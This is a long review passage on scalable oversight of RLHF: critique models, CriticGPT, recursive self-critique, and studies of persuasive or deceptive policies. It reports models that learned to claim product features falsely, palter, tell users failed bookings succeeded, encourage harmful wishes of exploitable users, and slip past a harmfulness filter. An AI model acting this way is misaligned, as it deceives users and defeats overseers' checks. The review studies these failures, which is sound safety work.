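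That is a fair point about practice, but it does little to defend this experiment. A developer who has to shorten inputs can choose tasks that fit. Shortening a story until most questions about it have no answer removes what the training is supposed to reward. The paper also described QuALITY as a test of questions about long passages without mentioning that the policy did not see most of each passage.

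They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They note that earlier debate experiments gave human judges less information than the debaters had. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help. In the 2024 debate study by Khan and colleagues, which supplied the human judgements for the task-specific reward model, judges had a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine, and in some conditions a second debater argued for the other side.

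The human raters in Wen and colleagues' study also had more information than the reward model, since they could look things up in the passage. A reward model without the passage imitates a rater who never opens it. A table in the paper's appendix does not list the passage among the reward model's inputs, but readers could not have worked out the setup from this, because the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, and the policy did receive part of it.

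The third defence is that the team did not intentionally elicit the misbehaviour. They did not prompt the policy to deceive, train it on deceptive examples, or explicitly reward it for misleading people. They argue that using a pipeline with an exploitable reward does not count as intentional elicitation, because every preference model is exploitable to some degree. They consider intentionality a spectrum and say people may disagree about where to draw the line.

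The most convincing part of the reply is that the policy's arguments worked even on people who had information the reward model lacked, which shows that persuasion can carry over from a proxy to people. But in the same reply the team describes the work as a model organism, a system that researchers deliberately build with a flaw in order to study it. The paper had presented its result as something that emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". Even if the team had no intention to deceive, the experiment may not represent normal training.

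The reading results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper made. A policy trained against a judge that cannot check its answers may learn arguments that also persuade people who can check those answers a little. The results provide much less evidence about what happens when the judge has the relevant information.

### A shop assistant that had the facts

In both the corrected and uncorrected runs, the policy and the reward model either both had the full story or both lacked it. Neither set of runs tested a policy that has the facts with a judge that lacks them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop with this setup in *RLHS*. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot which of three options has it. The chatbot has a table of every product's features, but the customer cannot see the table and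 may not see the prices either.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. They call this RLHF, but no person rated anything during training. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and judged each conversation as soon as it ended. The researchers also scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true score fell below zero.

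A second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what these trained models told customers. The title takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In each scenario, the researchers changed only what the chatbot's table listed for the feature the customer wanted. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B.

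| What the table listed | Replies claiming the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The chatbot had the relevant fact in its prompt each time, so shortened inputs cannot explain the change. Training made it claim the feature far more often, regardless of what the table listed. This suggests that training with a judge that lacks the facts can be enough to teach a policy to mislead, even when the policy has those facts.

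The paper also measures indifference to truth directly. The researchers asked the model whether a product had the feature and recorded p, the probability it gave to "yes". They then coded what it told the customer as y, equal to 1 if it claimed the feature and 0 if it denied it. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. A chatbot that claims every feature regardless of its own estimate has a correlation near zero and an index near 1. An honest chatbot's index is near 0, and so is that of a consistent liar, whose claims are always the opposite of what it believes. After training, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the products but had become less committed to reporting what it knew. They caution that token probabilities may not capture a model's beliefs completely.

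Some of the misleading replies were literally true, which made them harder to fault than a plain falsehood. The researchers call this paltering. In one scenario, the customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. Two of the three vacuums had one. Before training, the chatbot named both and gave the price of the cheaper one, $302. Afterwards, it recommended the third, at $268, as the cheapest option that "may meet" the requirement. The table did not specify that vacuum's filter, and the chatbot did not mention that the other two certainly qualified. Among the shop replies, paltering became 57.8 percentage points more common after training.

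OpenAI's o3-mini was the judge that identified paltering, and it is less clear how well people would agree with it. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 participants to look for paltering and three other kinds of empty or misleading language in 30 scenarios. The participants agreed with one another only slightly, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the category. In a second study, 300 people mostly agreed with the model after reading its reasoning, but the researchers acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced them. The figures in the table above are more reliable, because claiming a feature that the table marks as absent is a clear error.

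The effect was also much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of AI assistant, the four categories became about 8 to 10 points more common.

### What happened when people used the shop

Liang and colleagues tested their models on people, but only after training. They recruited 200 participants to shop in ten scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The others used a chatbot trained on feedback that the simulated customer gave only after learning how a purchase had turned out, a method the researchers call hindsight simulation. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their product met the requirement, and rated it again.

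| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True score | Buyers who returned the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. This is direct evidence that real people can be satisfied with advice that serves them badly, and that a policy can learn to give it without their feedback.

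The study has no group that used the chatbot before training, so it does not measure how much training on immediate feedback increased people's mistakes. It does show that changing what the judge knows changes what the chatbot learns. Both chatbots began as the same model, and the one trained on feedback from a judge who had seen the outcome was better. The explanation is that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can influence those expectations but not the product's actual features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

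The shop experiment is a realistic model of customer feedback, since a customer in a shop often cannot look up the facts. It is a pessimistic model of well-organised paid rating, because a developer could show paid raters the product table.

### Feedback from users

Users also differ from paid raters in what the policy can learn about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user reveals a good deal during a conversation. Micah Carroll worked on both this study and the later re-examination, which is one reason the re-examination separates user feedback from paid-rater feedback.

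Other language models played all the users in the study. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on these simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the therapy conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. In the political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

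In these cases, the policy pleased users by going along with a view or wish they already had. The booking conversations come closer to persuasion. A user asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Honest reports of the failure tended to get a thumbs-down, so the policy learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while treating the other users properly. Average ratings and general tests would be unlikely to reveal this. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when every user could be exploited, and the differences disappeared when only 2% could be.

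Filtering the training data with GPT-4o-mini, which discarded conversations it judged harmful, had mixed results. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from claiming false successes, but the policy learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings that got past the filter. It talked users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not experiment with real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They argue that Wen and colleagues' results make their own more credible, because misleading a paid rater should be harder than misleading a user. An effect on paid raters would then be a conservative estimate of the effect on users. The re-examination weakens that support, because the faults it found probably made the effect on raters larger.

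### The GPT-4o rollback

Something similar happened in a product with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May, OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

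The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This is the company's own diagnosis, and because it changed several things at once, it is unclear from the episode how much the user ratings contributed.

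Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The people whose approval helped to shape the model also helped judge whether it had improved, a problem Wen and colleagues had warned about.

The episode shows that training on approval can make a deployed model worse without its developer noticing. It is weaker evidence that such training teaches a model to defend wrong answers, because flattery can win approval without changing what anyone believes. A critic that lists flaws may also miss flattery. It can point out an invented quotation or a missing product feature, but a reply that merely encourages a bad decision may contain no false statement.

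## The case that AI critiques help raters find flaws

There is direct evidence that AI critiques help people notice flaws that somebody can put into words. Saunders and colleagues produced the first of this evidence in 2022, two years before Wen, Zhong and colleagues published their results on persuasion. Saunders's team measured what raters noticed with and without critiques, but did not train a policy on the assisted ratings.

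### One model to answer and to criticise

The task was topic-based summarisation, in which a model summarises one aspect of a text instead of the whole. In one example, the text is a story about a quiet king who does everything himself, and its last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. The model was asked for the story's setting and described a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the answer should have mentioned the video game.

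OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then criticised the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model to write critiques too. Finally, the contractors judged whether the model's critiques were helpful. The final training data for this task included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques.

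The finished model could write a summary, estimate whether a summary had flaws, describe a flaw, and estimate whether a critique was valid and helpful. Saunders and colleagues trained it on all these tasks together so that it could use the same knowledge to critique summaries as to write them. But it also has the same gaps in both roles, so if it misreads a passage when summarising it, it may misread it in the same way when checking the summary.

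The critic learned only by imitating people. It received no reward when raters accepted its critiques, so its training did not encourage it to make false problems sound convincing. For the same reason, the researchers thought it was unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written.

### Eight critiques next to each summary

Each question in the main experiment came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honest and one with a deliberately hidden flaw. For each summary, one rater worked alone and a different rater saw critiques from the model. None of the raters had read the text before.

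The raters had to list as many different flaws as they could and rate the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. They had no time limit. The researchers chose passages of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, longer than those in the training data, to give the critiques more chance to make a difference.

The critic wrote eight critiques of every summary, with varying randomness to make them differ. Raters saw the critiques without duplicates, ranked by the critic's own estimates of their helpfulness, and could see those estimates. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

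Raters with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took about as long as raters without them. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied, so much of what they listed was in the critic's wording. The increase was largest for minor flaws and for complaints that the summary left something out, and smaller for major and critical flaws and for inaccuracies.

In an earlier trial, the researchers varied the number of critiques. Raters listed an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. Four critiques may also have saved a little time, as raters took 5.8 minutes per summary with four and 6.3 with none or eight.

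Unaided raters criticised 54% of the model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6. With critiques, they criticised 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9. These changes do not by themselves show better judgement, because a list of alleged faults would probably lower ratings even if half of the faults were imaginary. The critic had to write something even about perfect summaries, and a rater who accepted a single nitpick had a reason to give less than 7, the rating for a perfect summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques raters adopted were fairly unimportant, and that summarisation has no objective standard for checking them.

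To improve training, critiques have to lower the ratings of bad answers by more than those of good ones. Only differences between scores matter, so critiques that lowered every rating by 0.7 would leave the policy's incentives unchanged.

The researchers had first tried a test closer to this, giving raters critiques while they compared two answers. They took the combined verdict of five unaided raters as the truth and asked whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Human-written critiques did, but the model's critiques produced only a small improvement, within the range of chance, and the researchers dropped this design because it needed so much labelling. The result is discouraging because RLHF normally uses comparisons, but the test was somewhat biased against the critic. If all five unaided raters missed a flaw, a rater who noticed it with the critic's help would be counted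 as wrong.

### Flaws that somebody planted

The summaries with hidden flaws gave Saunders and colleagues a better way to tell true critiques from false ones. They had asked the contractors to write summaries that were clearly wrong but whose flaws would take a reader a long time to find. A summary could, for example, contradict a detail buried in the text or leave out something important but easy to overlook. The contractor also wrote the critique that would expose the flaw.

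One of these summaries stated that Israeli soldiers had come to take away Yafa's mother. The critic pointed out that they had taken her father. An unaided rater also found this flaw, so a careful reader could find at least some of the planted flaws without a critique.

Afterwards, the contractor who had planted the flaw checked which raters had found it and judged whether their other critiques were valid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it and does not appear in the paper.

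| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (arithmetic) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The increase from 27% to 45% is a relative gain of 67%, although the paper's introduction describes it as finding the flaws 50% more often. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the company's summary of the study, gives the two percentages and uses the 50% figure only for the extra flaws that raters found in model-written summaries. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty, since each percentage has a standard error of 5 points, which would put the relative gain between about 30% and 100%. The 18-point difference is about two and a half times its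 standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is the study's best evidence that critiques improved what raters noticed, because the flaws were known in advance. It also counts against the worry that raters clicked on everything. If they had, their share of valid critiques should have been well below unaided raters', but it was only two points lower.

But raters who list more critiques with the same share of errors also list more invalid ones. If 71% of the critiques were valid and there were 0.96 valid critiques per summary, aided raters listed about 1.35 critiques per summary, of which 0.39 were invalid. By the same calculation, unaided raters listed about 0.85, of which 0.23 were invalid. Help therefore added roughly two valid critiques for every invalid one. Whether this is a net benefit depends on how much each kind of critique changes the rating, which the check did not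 measure.

The check also covered only summaries known to be bad. It suggests that critiques could lower a_w, the approval rate for wrong answers, but doesn't show how often invalid critiques would lead raters to reject good summaries.

Even with eight critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. People wrote these misleading summaries, whereas the policies in the persuasion experiments learned theirs through training. A contractor had to be able to state each planted flaw, because the check depended on the written critique, so a critic could in principle have described every flaw in the test. Training has no such restriction and can favour errors that run through a whole argument. The contractors were also trying to fool only a human reader, but a policy that learns from assisted ratings would be under pressure to fool both the reader and the critic.

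Summaries are also easy to check. Raters needed up to about ten minutes, and OpenAI describes the ease of the task as an important limitation. Saunders and colleagues conclude that success on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. The result could also be seen as more impressive for this reason, because a critic no more capable than the raters still found things they had overlooked.

### Whether the critic keeps up with the policy

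A critic that helps raters today may be useless once the policy improves, because the remaining mistakes will presumably be subtler. To study this, Saunders and colleagues trained five models of different capability and had each one criticise its own summaries. Raters then judged whether the critiques were helpful.

The better models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Raters found no flaw in more than 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. But the better models were also more likely to write a helpful critique of their own work, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which a rater had found a flaw unaided. Across the models tested, skill at criticising grew faster than the difficulty of finding flaws in the summaries. Even the best model's critiques were substantially less helpful than those people wrote.

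Larger models could also use a critique to rewrite a summary, and raters preferred the rewrite to the original. Small models gained little or nothing. This is weaker evidence for critiques than it seems, because the result appeared to be at least as good when a large model tried eight times to improve a summary without a critique and the researchers kept the version the model scored highest.

The trend may not last. Saunders and colleagues also ran the comparison on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words, where a program could determine which critiques were valid, and got less clear results. They write that they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental. They also did not know whether it would continue if reinforcement learning were used to train both answering and critiquing.

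### Telling that an answer is flawed, and saying what the flaw is

A person can sense that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. If language models are like this, a model's critique could omit flaws that the model has detected. Saunders and colleagues call the difference between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to describe them the gap between discrimination and critique.

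The gap compares two ways of choosing between two of the model's own answers to the same question. In the first, the model chose the answer it estimated was less likely to have flaws. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each valid flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won. The gap is the quality of the answers chosen the first way minus the quality of those chosen the second way.

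On summaries, the models were better at detecting flaws than at explaining them. Bigger models were better at both tasks, but the gap stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. OpenAI concluded that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate", and called reducing the gap an important priority for its alignment research.

The gap was also positive for a logic puzzle, but it was negative for addition and for multiple-choice reading questions, where using critiques to select answers gave better results than using the model's estimates. One reason is that a checker removed false critiques, while the estimates had no similar check.

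Some of what looks like a model's unspoken knowledge of flaws may be guesswork. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a particular contractor's style and guess that their summaries tend to have flaws, without having found one. A critique could not express this kind of guess, and raters should not want it to.

A further test used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries. The model's direct estimate of whether a summary had flaws identified the honest one more reliably than its critiques did, even though critiques were supposed to expose misleading summaries like these. Generating more critiques and using the one the model rated most helpful narrowed the gap, but the improvement levelled off before the critiques caught up. No person checked the critiques, however, and the researchers suspect that the model's helpfulness ratings favoured nitpicks over serious flaws.

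A classifier can also miss flaws that a critic finds. In their work on CriticGPT, OpenAI's later critic for code, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to extract all of a model's knowledge. If so, a small measured gap between a classifier and a critic would not prove that the critic reports every flaw the model could detect.

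The effect of a gap on a policy during training is a matter of theory. In a discussion they label "highly speculative", Saunders and colleagues consider a model that can produce some good answers but can't always explain why a worse answer is worse. When it can't, raters who depend on its critiques would fail to mark down the worse answer. Training on their ratings would recreate the original problem, with the critic's blind spots in place of the rater's.

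The researchers tried a mild version of this pressure without training anything. They generated several summaries and kept the one whose critique was least damaging. Choosing from four summaries worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have worked worse than choosing from four. The results were noisy, and the researchers took them to suggest that their critiques were not yet a reliable way to tell good summaries from bad.

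### Whether critiques are easier to check than answers

The case for critiques assumes that checking a critique is easier than judging the answer. In the 2022 study, two raters who compared critiques for helpfulness agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than two raters who compared answers. This is some evidence against the assumption, but the critique raters may have disagreed more about how much a true critique mattered than about whether it was true.

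Saunders and colleagues also tried to make checking faster by having the model quote the relevant parts of the text. The quotations saved a little under a minute per summary and did not change the number of flaws raters found. Highlighting words that the critique and the text had in common saved almost as much time.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) extended the assumption in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They proposed that critiquing a critique is easier than writing the original critique, and that the same holds at every further level. If so, people who cannot judge an AI system's answer might judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique.

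The participants were 32 university graduates, most of them experienced data annotators. They worked on 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five kinds of Chinese exam. At the lowest level, participants answered the question and explained their reasoning. At the next level, a different participant read two such answers, criticised them and chose an answer. At the level above that, a participant read two critiques along with the answers they discussed, and again chose an answer. Participants had up to 20 minutes for each step.

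Someone who judges two critiques benefits from the work of four other people, so Wen, Lou and colleagues compared the results with majority votes that took the same total effort. They counted each answer or critique as one unit of work, so judging two critiques counted as the same amount of work as collecting five separate answers.

| Exam | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Vote among five answers | Vote among critiques, same effort |
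|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level on every exam, but most of the rise seems to come from having more people work on each question. Judging two critiques beat a vote among critiques by zero to four percentage points, and with 64 questions, one question is worth 1.6 points. The researchers tried a third level on English and mathematics, where accuracy reached 67.2% and 93.8%, respectively. Those scores were 3.9 and 2.6 points higher than the best vote at equal effort, a difference of two or three questions.

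Judging critiques took less time than answering on Chinese reading (an average of 10.3 minutes, down from 17.8), but slightly more on mathematics (15.5 minutes, up from 14.6).

The experiment more relevant to RLHF replaced the lower levels with AI output. Wen, Lou and colleagues chose harder mathematics and English questions, on which two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 (with about 7 billion and 72 billion parameters) did better than the participants.

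| Exam and model | People answering alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did far better with AI output than alone, but much of the gain came from the AI's own ability. On English with the larger model, their accuracy rose from 34.4% to 67.2% when they judged its answers, but those answers were already right 65.6% of the time, so the participants added about one correct answer per 64 questions. People were more accurate than the AI output they were judging in ten of twelve comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. This is encouraging evidence that people can correct a system more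 capable than they are. However, accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four rows, so the results do not show that each further level is easier.

The researchers had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, two of the model's outputs could disagree, and a judge who saw this would know that something needed checking. A policy that has learned a persuasive mistake might make it every time, and this filter would have excluded the questions where that happens.

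When Wen, Lou and colleagues had models judge pairs of answers without any people, the models did much better if the answers disagreed, with one right and one wrong, than if both were wrong. A version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters chose the right option 55.5% of the time in the first case and 1.1% in the second. Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google, scored 42.3% and 13.6%. The researchers concluded that current models struggle with recursive critique and suggested training them for it.

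Nobody in any of these experiments was trying to mislead. Participants were told to give clear and honest reasoning, and training did not push the models to persuade anyone. Participants at every level could also see the original question and the answers, so their scores show how well people solve a problem with other people's notes and do not isolate how well they recognise a false critique.

Another approach is to accept only critiques that are easy to check, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes for evaluating models. Each critique must come with a witness, meaning evidence such as a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction, and it counts only if a verifier can confirm that evidence within a fixed budget. A critique that took hours of tracing through a program to confirm would be rejected, even if it were true.

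On its own, the rule would reward a policy for hiding its mistakes, because a flaw that nobody can demonstrate in time would not be penalized. The proposal therefore lets a critic object that an answer is too obscure, by pointing to specific gaps that prevent anyone from checking it within the budget. The tangled programs in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment could then lose approval for being impossible to review, even if the critic had not found the bug.

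## CriticGPT catches more bugs and reports more false ones than human reviewers

Saunders and colleagues' critic learned by imitating people, and it commented on summaries that a rater could check within minutes. In 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, which critiques code. The company trained it with RLHF, the method the critic was meant to improve.

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT from a GPT-4-family model, starting from the same training checkpoint as the ChatGPT versions they compared it with. Its critiques quote passages from an answer and comment on each. The questions came from ChatGPT's training pipeline. The researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and gave the critic the largest block of code from each. Most earlier experiments on helping human judges had used multiple-choice questions about short stories, so this material was much closer to what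 paid raters see.

### Contractors plant the bugs

To create most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code, then described it as if they had found it in a code review. McAleese and colleagues call this tampering. In their example, a function should return n separate empty lists. The contractor replaces the line that creates them with one that looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times. The program runs and its output looks right, but anything added to one list appears in all of them.

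Contractors could test their bugs on a critic. The researchers asked them to run it three times on each bug and make sure it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. They also replaced the critic twice during several months of data collection, so ChatGPT had missed many of the bugs and an early CriticGPT had missed many others.

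The same contractor then saw four critiques of the tampered program side by side. Models had written three, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- whether it pointed out the planted bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one false problem
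- how concise it was
- how good it was overall

Contractors tended to score their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique.

The remaining steps were ordinary RLHF, which fitted a reward model to the contractors' overall rankings and then trained the critic with PPO. CriticGPT could therefore gain reward by making false problems sound convincing, an incentive that was absent from the 2022 critic's training.

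### What a known bug gives the person judging

Planting a bug makes critiques easier to judge. With a critique of an ordinary program, the contractor has to work out whether a reported problem, such as a failure on some rare input, is real, whether it matters, and whether the program has a worse problem that the critique missed. A contractor who has just planted a serious bug already knows one thing a good critique must mention and can quickly check for it. Planting a bug also guarantees that there is a serious flaw to find. Many ordinary answers have none, and comparing critiques of those would teach the critic little about finding one.

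Contractors' ratings support this. Contractors agreed with one another more often about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially on poorly rated code taken unmodified from ChatGPT's data. They agreed significantly more on tampered code, where they had a description of the bug.

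McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered code, and these were far worse at finding bugs, including naturally occurring ones. The researchers suspect that disagreements among contractors produced a poor reward model. GPT-4 judged this test instead of people, so the result is less certain than the main ones.

However, knowing about the planted bug does not help contractors judge a critique's other claims. They still have to check each one, and may not be able to. The paper's results on bugs caught are therefore more trustworthy than its results on false problems, which depend on contractors recognising that a reported problem is false.

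### Critics against paid reviewers

To compare CriticGPT with people, contractors reviewed programs and wrote their own critiques. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task, which they did 4% of the time. The median review took about fifty minutes, so they had much more time to check the code than the programmers in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study, who had ten minutes.

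The researchers gave some contractors a review form already filled in with the critic's comments, which the contractors could keep, edit, delete or add to. Contractors then rated all the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own.

McAleese and colleagues used two sets of programs. One contained planted bugs that they had held back from training. The other contained natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had pointed out when giving the answer a low score. The natural bugs were less severe on average and, as expected given that a person had already found each of them, easier for people to find.

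ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The test was partly biased against the models, because contractors had chosen bugs that a critic sometimes missed. But it also favoured CriticGPT, which had been trained on thousands of critiques of bugs planted by the same pool of people, while the human reviewers had no such training.

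After reading the human critiques, the researchers attributed most of the difference to three causes. The most important was that unaided contractors made fewer comments, despite the time they spent. They also sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the bugs were hard. McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely outperform the models, but their claim is about the contractors who supply ChatGPT's ratings, the relevant group for RLHF.

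However, contractors working alone reported far fewer false problems and nitpicks than either model. CriticGPT reported substantially fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as "quite high".

In one printed critique, CriticGPT caught the real security flaw in the function that should open files only inside "/safedir", but it also raised other issues that the researchers acknowledge it overstated. It objected that the function opens files only for reading, which it said could create "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", and warned that printing an error message might expose sensitive details. It ended by insisting on repairs.

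The second critique is of a program that encrypts and decrypts text. CriticGPT commented that the program imports its encryption library under a risky name, and that it discards an authentication tag, a short code that reveals whether someone has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues write that at least one of the comments is false, but don't say which. The program does discard the tag, so the false comment is presumably the one about the library's name. Both comments are worded with equal confidence, and a rater who didn't know how this library is packaged would have to look it up to find out which was false.

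### What the 63% compares

The best-known figure from the study is that people preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, but accounts differ on what those critiques were compared with. They were compared with critiques written by people, according to the paper's abstract, but with critiques written by ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). The tech news site The Decoder repeated the announcement's version.

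Both are right, because the two results happen to be almost identical. The paper's appendix lists them together:

| Bugs in the program | Critiques compared | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 62.8% |
| Natural | CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Natural | Contractor with CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| Planted | CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | more than 80% |

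Raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT and to people for different reasons. OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT's lower rate of nitpicks and false problems. People had even lower rates, so raters must have preferred CriticGPT to them for other qualities, most plausibly because it found more bugs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024) confused the two comparisons, reporting the preference over people but attributing it to fewer nitpicks.

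The margins of error are also wider than they look, because McAleese and colleagues give 69% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error each way. A conventional 95% interval for the comparison with unaided contractors would run from about 58% to 67%. CriticGPT's lead is therefore secure, though its exact size is uncertain.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a later paper on automated code checking, points out that the CriticGPT study reports preferences and comparisons between critiques, so none of these percentages is a rate of bugs caught. Similarly, OpenAI's statement that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time" means that another contractor preferred the aided person's critique in about 60% of comparisons, not that aided people gave more accurate ratings.

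### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

The trade-off between recall and precision also appeared between models. Those that invented more bugs caught more real ones. Probability explains much of this. Suppose, hypothetically, that each comment has a 20% chance of naming the planted bug and a 15% chance of being false. A critique with two comments then catches the bug 36% of the time and includes a false problem 28% of the time. With eight comments, the figures are 83% and 73%.

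In this example, 85% of the comments are true whether the critique is short or long. But the contractors recorded whether a critique contained at least one false problem, which is more likely in a longer critique. Human reviewers may therefore have done well on this measure partly because they made fewer comments, and not only because they were more careful.

Extra comments are probably also worse than the earlier ones. After a critic names the most obvious fault, it has to move on to problems it is less confident about, and if it must keep commenting on a nearly sound program, it will end up nitpicking or inventing faults.

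Training made CriticGPT more cautious. Without any further search, its critiques were more precise than ChatGPT's but could be less thorough on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the lower thoroughness to CriticGPT's caution and to the smaller amount of computing power used to train it. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similarly small amount of training, CriticGPT was both more precise and more thorough on natural bugs. They also found that, as a side effect of tampering, the critic had learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors seldom planted.

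### Force Sampling Beam Search

To make the critic more thorough without retraining it, the researchers added a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs while the critic writes. Ordinary beam search builds a text in stages and keeps the most promising versions as it goes. This variant also forces the critic to quote passages of the answer, called highlights, and comment on each, so a critic that would have stopped after one comment goes on to comment on other parts of the program.

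The search takes 28 samples for each program, and the reward model scores them. The winning critique is the one with the highest total of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

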